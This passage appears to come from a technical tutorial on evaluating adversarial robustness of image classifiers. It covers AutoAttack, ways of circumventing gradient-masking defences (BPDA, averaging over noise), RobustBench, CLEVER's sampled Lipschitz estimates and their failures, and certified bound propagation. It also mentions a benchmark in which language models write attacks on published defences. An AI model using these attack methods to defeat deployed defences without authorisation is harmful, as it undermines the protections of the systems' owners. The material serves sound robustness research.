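If the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_j$ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the scores by a large positive constant can make a network this confident without changing any predicted label. In a two-class network, for example, multiplying the scores by 100 turns a margin of 1.2 into 120. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

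In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. The network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.7%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the attack far more effective, and using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores lowered accuracy to 41.2%.

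The negative margin, which Carlini and Wagner used in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, doesn't saturate in this way, but it still changes with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the difference between the highest and the third-highest score, $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. For example, a correctly classified input has a DLR loss of −0.5 whether its scores are 5, 3 and 1 or 500, 300 and 100. In the paper that introduced DLR, attacks using the plain margin loss left some networks with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never left a network with more than 5 points less.

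The attack may not get far enough if its step size is too small, and it jumps around the ball without settling on a maximum if the step size is too large. Croce and Hein's PGD variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, which for a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if, since the last check, fewer than three quarters of the steps raised the loss or neither the best loss nor the step size changed. On 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, it beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with nearly useless gradients, where huge steps worked best because they amount to trying random points.

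### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so there is no temptation to stop tuning once the defence looks good. The last column gives each attack's largest gap behind the best single attack, in percentage points, across the networks in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Part | Search | What it adds | Worst shortfall |
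|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps towards any wrong class | A cheap standard attack, and the best part against randomised defences | 89 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Nine runs of 100 steps, each towards one of the highest-scoring wrong classes | Works whatever the scale of the scores | Under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | Nine runs of 100 steps that look for the nearest misclassified input | Minimises distance, so it also gives an upper bound on $r^*$ | 59 |
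| Square Attack | Up to 5,000 random changes, with no gradients | Works when the gradient is useless | 70 |

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Its accuracy figure is therefore lower than the strongest single attack's when different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 20.4% under Square Attack, 32.3% under targeted DLR and 18.5% under the full combination, even though FAB broke no inputs.

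Aiming at one wrong class at a time can also make an attack much stronger. For three of the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under attack was more than 11 points lower when the DLR attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately than when it aimed for any wrong class.

### How weak attacks misled evaluators

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the counterexamples. Other researchers call this gradient masking, and it is also an objection to CLEVER, the score based on sampled gradients. The three researchers wrote attacks that worked around the obfuscation and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh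 partially, within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper.

Suppose that a designer defends the two-input network by adding a layer that rounds each input to the nearest tenth. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The point (0.7, 0.7) is still a counterexample, since rounding doesn't change it. Athalye and his co-authors get around such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which keeps the rounding when it computes the output but substitutes a smooth function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, when it computes the gradient. PGD then works as it did before the designer added the layer. For defences that add random noise, they average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

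An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Researchers soon began to report adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these were often too weak as well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and circumvented all of them, although every defence's designers had attempted an adaptive evaluation. Designers probably miss stronger attacks partly because they have little incentive to keep searching after the first few fail.

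Croce and Hein tested whether a fixed set of attacks could catch such errors without adaptation. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results, with networks named after the papers that proposed them.

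| Network | Accuracy in original paper | APGD with cross-entropy alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki et al. 2019, MNIST | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |
| Pang et al. 2020, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang 2019, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Madry et al. 2018, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Zhang et al. 2020, MNIST | 96.38% | 95.32% | 93.96% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy attacks would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for the network of Pang and colleagues, whose actual robust accuracy is zero. The network of Wang and Zhang, which had seemed far more robust than that of Madry and colleagues, simply trained on PGD examples, turned out to be considerably less robust. Networks trained on adversarial examples generally lost only a few points of measured robust accuracy.

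Zhang and colleagues also proved a certified accuracy of 93.32% for their network in the last row, so its robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and AutoAttack's 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates it by at most 0.64 points, while the original attack overestimated it by at least 2.4. Most networks have no such proof, so AutoAttack's remaining error on them is unknown.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six randomised networks, testing three of them at two radii. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. They averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step, except on the three networks tested at two radii, where the randomness had little influence.

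### Warning signs and tests

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible when an attack works properly. Athalye and his co-authors list several, and the table adds others that follow from Croce and Hein's findings.

| Warning sign | Why it points to the attack | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack breaks inputs that PGD doesn't | PGD has the same information and the gradient as well | Run Square Attack on every input that survives PGD |
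| Accuracy stays well above zero at very large ε | A ball that contains every possible picture contains misclassified ones | Raise ε in stages up to the full pixel range |
| One step works better than many | Extra steps should only improve the search | Compare the one-step method with PGD at the same ε |
| Random points break inputs that PGD doesn't | PGD should beat blind guessing | Draw thousands of points around each surviving input |
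| Many gradient entries are exactly zero | The attack cannot move those coordinates | Count the zeros, divide the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, and attack again |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts | The search had not finished | Double the budget until the figure stops changing |
| One input gets different labels in repeated runs | Each gradient reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over at least 20 draws |

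The test with a large ε has an exact threshold. As the grey image example showed, no network can have robust accuracy above 10% at ε = 0.5 with ten equally common classes. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at this radius must have missed counterexamples. The test requires neither a second attack nor knowledge of the defence.

One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's results clearly shows the first warning sign. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, while cross-entropy APGD reduced it only to 40.0%. The network's original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy.

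Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from small random changes to the input. SPSA was stronger than PGD on only one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. But SPSA can do worse than PGD because it is weak, and for most models it used only 16 samples per estimate. It can also get stuck where PGD does. In the two-input network, SPSA would move away from (0, 0), since small changes to the right lower the margin. In the flat left quarter, changes of 0.001 or less, the size used in that study, almost never affect the margin, so SPSA would stall as PGD does. Square Attack is a better test because it makes changes as large as ε allows.

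Carlini and colleagues set out how to evaluate a defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but Croce and Hein found that papers that tried to follow this advice could still get the evaluation wrong.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers explain that a fixed test can only be fair if it excludes networks that defeat standard attacks for trivial reasons. The leaderboard therefore admits only networks whose gradients are generally non-zero, whose output involves no randomness, and which don't solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. The organisers acknowledge that these rules exclude some potentially useful defences. However, no standard attack works reliably on the excluded networks.

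The leaderboard's organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting submitted figures. Each of its four parts attacks only the images that the earlier parts failed to break. If the software flags a result that looks unreliable, the organisers try adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

The table shows the leading figures, as of May 2026, from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns are for MeanSparse, a method that modifies networks after training. The first of these shows its accuracy under AutoAttack alone, as listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), and the second shows its accuracy in RobustBench's own tables.

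| Data and perturbation | Leader, unaltered images | Leader, robust | MeanSparse, AutoAttack alone | MeanSparse, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead in all four rows. In RobustBench's tables it is second in three and third in the fourth, with accuracies 2.2 to 3.2 points lower than under AutoAttack. For older networks these tables list the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so somebody probably attacked MeanSparse with something stronger. If so, the ranking depends partly on which networks have been attacked most thoroughly, and differences of one or two points between them mean little.

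The larger differences are not in doubt. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under attack, while the leader classifies 73.71% correctly under attack. Robust networks are still somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the ten most robust networks for each data set and norm with the best network trained without regard to robustness, and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. He also notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so these figures may reflect how often people submit networks more than what current methods can do.

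### Can evaluation be automated?

For deterministic image classifiers with useful gradients and an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limit, automated attacks already work fairly well. AutoAttack needs no expert, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also uses a program to choose which attacks to combine. But such a program can only choose from the attacks it is given, so it can't find the new idea that an unusual defence may require.

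Attacks are less settled for other perturbation sets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a new attack that can change at most 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. It succeeded on six example images where two established attacks both failed. The examples were chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often this happens, but an evaluator using only the older attacks would have called all six vulnerable inputs robust.

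The remaining expert work is to read a defence, work out why standard attacks fail on it, and write one that works. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this without help. A model has to write an attack on a published image defence, and its score is the attack's success rate. Because the defences are real research code, a model that did well could do much of the work that Tramèr and his co-authors did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* describes the task as hard but within reach for the models of early 2025, and models have become much better at programming since.

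The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) is more pessimistic. It points out that progress has been slow even on small image perturbations, which it calls a toy problem, and partly blames evaluations that lacked rigour. Image classifiers at least have a precise set of allowed perturbations and a clear definition of a mistake. The paper argues that both are harder to define for large language models, so evaluators cannot easily agree on what counts as a successful attack.

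## Estimating the safe radius from sampled gradients

A failed attack gives no lower bound on $r^*$. A limit on how fast the margin can fall would provide one, but the steepest slope is hard to find in a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. CLEVER estimates that slope from random samples.

### The Lipschitz bound

Let $L$ be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. The dual norm, $\|\cdot\|_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, gives the fastest possible change per unit of $\ell_p$ distance. As with the linear score earlier, it is the sum of the absolute slopes for $\ell_\infty$ and the ordinary length of the gradient for $\ell_2$. Adding up the slopes along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0 + \delta$ gives

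$$g(x_0 + \delta) = g(x_0) + \int_0^1 \nabla g(x_0 + t\delta) \cdot \delta \, dt \;\geq\; g(x_0) - L\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as $\|\delta\|_p \leq g(x_0)/L$, so no smaller perturbation changes the class. If $L$ comes from a ball of radius $R$, the argument covers only perturbations inside that ball, and the safe radius is the smaller of $g(x_0)/L$ and $R$. With several classes, the evaluator computes this radius for each wrong class $j$, using $f_y - f_j$ as the margin, and keeps the smallest. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but Weng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if $L$ is the steepest slope in any direction.

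$L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. In the two-input network, the gradient is (−2, 0) where both ReLUs are active, (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) where one is, and (0, 0) where neither is. The absolute values of the gradient's components sum to 2 or 0, so $L = 2$ and the bound is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which equals $r^*$.

The bound is exact here because the margin falls at its steepest rate from the start. If the original input were (−0.5, 0), where the margin is also 1.2, the nearest misclassified input would be 0.85 away, but the bound would still be 0.6 because it applies the steepest rate to the flat stretch too.

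Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan point out in their 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The guaranteed upper bound that is easiest to compute is the product of the layers' norms. In the two-input network, each ReLU's input changes by at most 2 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance, and adding the two ReLUs doubles this to 4, which gives a radius of only 0.3. The bound is loose because $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ cannot both rise at their maximum rates at once.

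This kind of loss builds up with depth. Luo and colleagues describe a refined $\ell_2$ bound. If the layers' dominant directions were random and independent, this bound would be smaller than the product by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers, or almost 30,000 for ten layers. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how loose the product can be.

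Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately. It fixes the ReLUs that cannot change state and lets every unstable one be on or off. In the example, the first slope lies between −2 and 0 and the second between −1 and 1, so $L$ is at most 3. LipMIP uses integer programming to consider only combinations of ReLU states that can occur together, and finds the exact value of $L$.

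| Method | $L$ for the two-input network, $\ell_\infty$ | Radius | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Fast-Lip | 3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| LipMIP | 2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| CLEVER | 2 | 0.6 | No |

LipMIP is far too slow for large image classifiers, and this is the gap that CLEVER was meant to fill.

### The CLEVER algorithm

For one image and one wrong class, CLEVER takes five steps:

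1. It draws 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius $R$ around the image.
2. It computes the gradient of the margin at each point with a backward pass, and keeps the largest dual norm in the batch.
3. It repeats this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the upper end point of that distribution as $L$.
5. It returns $g(x_0)/L$ or $R$, whichever is smaller.

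The fourth step is there because the largest slope in a sample is usually below the true maximum. A theorem from extreme value theory states that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, and the slopes in the ball are bounded, so Weng and colleagues chose this one. Its distribution function is

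$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^c\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

and 1 above $a$. The parameters $b$ and $c$ set the width and shape, and $a$ is the end point.

In the two-input network, the slope is 2 on three quarters of the square, so every batch has a maximum of 2 and no extrapolation is needed. With $R = 1$, the score is 0.6. PGD started from (0, 0) never moves, but CLEVER gets the right answer for the same input because it samples across the whole square.

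The example also shows a weakness in the theory. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. With enough samples per batch, every batch has the same maximum, and the distribution that the theorem describes doesn't exist. The Weibull curve can therefore only approximate the distribution of maxima for ReLU networks, though the approximation may be good if the network has so many linear pieces that the values look continuous. A goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the curve for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network. But the test only checks the fit to the sampled maxima, so it can't rule out steeper slopes that the samples missed.

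### Results on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, four on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with $R = 5$ throughout. They scored 500 test images for each of the two smaller data sets and 100 for ImageNet, then compared the scores with the distances at which attacks found counterexamples. For each image they targeted three wrong classes, including a random one and the one with the highest probability. The table shows average $\ell_2$ distances for six of the networks, using Carlini and Wagner's attack.

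| Network | Attack, random class | CLEVER, random class | Attack, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 7 layers, bounded ReLU | 1.92 | 2.57 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

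Most scores are below the attack distance, as a lower bound should be, and often within a factor of two or three of it. Any score above the attack distance is wrong as a lower bound. The average score exceeded the average attack distance on the bounded-ReLU network for both target classes, and on both networks with a single hidden layer for the runner-up class, so at least one image in each case had a score that was too high. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, it did so for at most 4%.

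A bounded ReLU caps large values, so it is flat above the cap as well as below zero. Replacing a network's ordinary ReLUs with bounded ones raised its score for a random class from 1.23 to 2.57, which Weng and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness. But the attack found closer counterexamples than before. The flat parts more likely caused the samples to miss steep slopes. The bounded-ReLU network's score also changed more with the number of batches than any other network's.

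For $\ell_\infty$, the ImageNet scores never exceeded an attack distance, but this doesn't show that the estimates of $L$ were right. The scores were about three to ten times smaller than the better attack's average distance. When the Lipschitz bound is that loose, the estimate of $L$ can be several times too low before the score exceeds the attack distance.

On a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card of the time, one batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, so the full 500 batches took 24 to 74 minutes for one image and one wrong class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score. But even 50 batches per class would take about 40 hours on MobileNet to cover all 999 wrong classes of one ImageNet picture. Weng and colleagues computed scores over all wrong classes only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

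### Why the samples can miss the steepest slope

Suppose that the margin is steep only where ten coordinates are all in the top tenth of their range. A uniform sample lands there with probability $10^{-10}$, so a million samples hit the region 0.0001 times on average. A network with ten inputs can have exactly this property. Take

$$g(x) = 1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\min_i x_i - 0.8)$$

around the original input 0, with $R = 1$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance. (A few ReLUs can compute the minimum.) The margin is 1 almost everywhere, but it drops to −1 in the corner where every input is 1, and $r^* = 0.9$. The true $L$ is 10, so the valid Lipschitz bound is only 0.1. Almost certainly, all of CLEVER's 512,000 gradients would be zero, and it would return the cap of 1, which is above even $r^*$. Fitting a distribution doesn't help, because the observed values contain no trace of the steep region.

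High dimensions also push the samples towards the edge of the ball. In the 784 dimensions of a digit image, 99% of the volume of an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.97 from the centre. The attack found counterexamples at a distance of about 2, and a uniform sample has a chance of around $10^{-312}$ of falling that close. CLEVER therefore measures slopes on heavily distorted digits, and its estimate relies on these slopes being at least as steep as the ones near the original. A smaller $R$ brings the samples closer, but the score cannot exceed $R$.

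Weng and colleagues recommend starting with few batches and doubling the number until the score stops changing. This detects ordinary sampling noise, but it would miss the error in the ten-input example, where the wrong score would be stable from the first batch.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Within months, Ian Goodfellow published an objection, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each input up to one of, say, 255 levels, which changes the network's behaviour very little. But its slope is zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

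Rounding the two-input network's inputs to the nearest tenth shows the effect. Inputs from 0.65 upwards round to 0.7, so the true minimal distortion is 0.65, but CLEVER returns $R$ for any choice of $R$.

The Lipschitz bound doesn't apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a narrow ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and by narrowing the ramps he can make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient as small as he likes. On images the ramps must be extremely narrow, since every pixel of every sample is another chance to hit one. With 784 pixels and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up less than one part in 400 million of each step to keep the expected number of hits below one. Ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot represent such a ramp, so in practice it would be a jump again. The argument is correct in exact arithmetic,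 but the plain staircase is the greater practical threat.

Goodfellow also points out that computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so any non-constant function they compute changes in small jumps and doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. He adds that units can saturate. For example, a sigmoid, an activation function that levels off at 0 and 1, has a computed slope of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic once its input exceeds about 17. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a high score can mean either that the network is robust or that the measurement failed.

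Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation instead of comparing nearby outputs, so small rounding errors do little harm. It also uses the scores before they become probabilities, which avoids saturation at the output. Goodfellow's objection also covers saturated units inside the network, and using these scores doesn't help with those.

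For layers without a useful gradient, they used the backward-pass substitution of Athalye et al., which ignores the rounding when computing gradients. They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images.

| Input transformation | CLEVER, runner-up | CLEVER, random class | CLEVER, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 8 bits per colour reduced to 3 | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
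| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, whereas an unmodified CLEVER would have had no gradient to measure and returned its cap. This shows that an evaluator who knows about a masking layer can stop it from inflating the score. The score still isn't a lower bound, because the substituted gradient belongs to a different function.

Rounding the inputs of the two-input network to whole numbers shows the problem. An input just above (0.5, 0) becomes (1, 0), which the network misclassifies, so $r^* = 0.5$. With $R = 1$, the substituted gradients still give $L = 2$ and a score of 0.6, which is too high even though the sampling found the steepest slope. An evaluator who knew $L$ exactly could get a valid bound by subtracting from the score the largest distance that rounding can move an input, 0.5, which leaves 0.1. The same effect can occur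 in the DenseNet test, where reducing a pixel to 3 bits leaves level 32 at 32 but turns level 31 into 0, so a change of one level becomes a change of 32.

Goodfellow is therefore right that CLEVER provides no lower bound, and the reply doesn't refute this. But we can't infer from his staircase how often the score fails on networks that weren't designed to fool it. The original experiments are better evidence on that, and they include failures on ordinary networks such as Inception-v3.

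The reply also introduces a second-order score, for networks with smooth activations. It uses the exact slope $b$ at the original input and samples only the curvature. If the curvature in the ball is at most $a$, the margin stays non-negative up to the radius

$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g(x_0)}}{a}.$$

For the one-input margin $1 - x^2$ at $x_0 = 0$ with $R = 1$, the slope is 0 and the curvature is 2, so the second-order score is 1, which is the exact safe radius. The first-order bound gives 0.5. On a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. The second-order score is useless for ReLU networks because their curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks. It also has the same weakness as the first-order score, because the curvature is a sampled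 maximum.

### Sampling methods that state their probability

CLEVER estimates the worst case from random samples. Other sampling methods test whether only a small share of the perturbation set breaks the property, which is a weaker claim but one that random samples can support.

The simplest version draws points and counts failures. If 6,905 uniform samples contain no failure, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that less than 0.1% of the set fails. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples.

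Rare-event estimation, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, can estimate much smaller probabilities by splitting the event into stages. Each stage keeps the samples with the lowest margins, for example the lowest tenth, and moves copies of them at random without letting their margins rise above the cutoff for that tenth. This repeats until margins fall below zero. Each stage multiplies the probability by a tenth, so six stages reach one in a million with a few thousand samples per stage. The accuracy of the estimated failing share depends on how thoroughly the copies explore each level. The method also needs the margin to fall gradually. In the ten-input example, the margin is flat outside the steep corner, so there are no intermediate levels to follow.

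Conformal methods give an explicit guarantee. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the version in the newest release of NNV:

1. The tool runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate it.
2. It measures the surrogate's error on fresh calibration samples.
3. It computes the set of outputs that the surrogate can produce and enlarges it by one of the largest errors measured.
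4. If the enlarged set contains no output that breaks the property, the tool reports "unsat", meaning verified.

With 9,230 calibration samples, there is at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of samples that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. This is the smallest sample for which the second-largest error is enough. Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on TinyYOLO, an object detector from VNN-COMP. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 instances at random, with ε = 1/255, and the tool reported all three as verified in 111 to 132 seconds each. The method's running time depends on how long the network takes to run and not on its number of unstable neurons, so the method works on networks too large for exact analysis.

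This guarantee is compatible with the existence of counterexamples. In the two-input network at ε = 0.601, just past $r^*$, about 0.08% of the square is misclassified. A set that covers 99.9% of outputs can leave all of these out, and the tool could correctly report the property as verified in the conformal sense. In the ten-input network only about one point in $10^{13}$ is misclassified, so the conformal claim would be true and CLEVER's would be false, but neither would warn of an adversary who goes straight to the corner. (Randomized smoothing also has a small probability of error, but its certificates cover every perturbation within the radius.)

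Conformal verification provides only probabilistic guarantees, according to the description of NNV in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It suits questions about random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the samples follow the real distribution. For an adversarial question, readers need to know which mode produced a verdict, because NNV uses the same word whether or not the conformal mode produced it. Ladner and colleagues report that n2v, a Python successor to NNV that entered the competition in 2026, also has a conformal mode.

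### CLEVER in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still cite CLEVER, but mainly as background. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists it among earlier ways to estimate local Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues write that it scales well and often gives tight estimates but provides no formal certificate. Neither source shows how many engineers still run it.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proven bounds on the Lipschitz constant $L$ within a given region. In experiments comparing an ordinary network with one trained to have small gradients, at radii from 1/256 to 1/2, the bounds were broadly in line with how often attacks succeeded. An evaluator who needs a lower bound on the safe radius should use a method of this kind or the bound propagation described in the next section.

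CLEVER can still be used to cross-check an attack. If its score exceeds the distance of a known counterexample, the sampled gradients are misleading, and gradient-based attacks on the same network may be unreliable too. A score far below the attack distance is less informative, since either a weak attack or a loose Lipschitz bound can cause it.

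## Proving a safe radius with bound propagation

CLEVER can overestimate the safe radius because it relies on sampled slopes. Bound propagation instead computes limits that hold for every input in the ball of radius ε. It starts from the allowed range of each input coordinate and works through the network, using the limits on each layer's values to derive limits for the next. The last step gives a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is zero or higher, ε is a proven lower bound on $r^*$.

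### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores one lower and one upper limit for every neuron. If the inputs of a linear layer lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs lie in the box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, and $|W|$ the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

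In the two-input network, both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The sums $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ then lie between −2ε and 2ε, and each ReLU outputs at most 2ε. Subtracting both from 1.2 gives

$$g(x) \geq 1.2 - 4\varepsilon,$$

which proves robustness up to ε = 0.3, half the true value of 0.6.

The product of layer norms gave the same radius for the same reason. The two sums cannot both reach 2ε at once, but IBP subtracts 2ε twice. This looseness grows quickly with depth, even without any ReLUs. For example, a layer that outputs $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ returns the original inputs when applied twice, so if the inputs lie between −ε and ε, the outputs of ten such layers do too. But IBP widens the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, so its final bounds are ±32ε.

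### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the version called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, the verifier from the rotation experiments, uses much the same method.

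Linear layers need no approximation. Neither does a ReLU whose input has a fixed sign, since it either passes the input on or outputs zero. If the input $z$ of an unstable ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, two lines enclose the output:

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, because any other line that stays above the ReLU is at least as high over the whole range. The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. CROWN and DeepPoly pick the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area is $\alpha l^2/2 + (1 - \alpha)u^2/2$, so the slope is 1 if $u > |l|$ and 0 if $u < |l|$.

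CROWN then works backwards from the margin:

1. It computes $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU by applying the whole procedure to the part of the network before it.
2. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. It replaces each ReLU output by a line. If the output has a negative weight, a larger output lowers the margin, so CROWN uses the upper line. If the weight is positive, it uses the lower line.
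4. It substitutes the preceding linear layer, collects terms, and repeats step 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. It computes the minimum of the resulting linear function over the ball. For a function $a \cdot x + b$ and an $\ell_p$ ball around $x_0$, this is $a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_q$, with the dual norm from the Lipschitz bound.

In the two-input network, both ReLUs have weight −1, so both take their upper line. With $l = -2\varepsilon$ and $u = 2\varepsilon$, this line is $z/2 + \varepsilon$. Substitution gives

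$$g(x) \;\geq\; 1.2 - \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \varepsilon\right) - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + \varepsilon\right) = 1.2 - 2\varepsilon - x_1.$$

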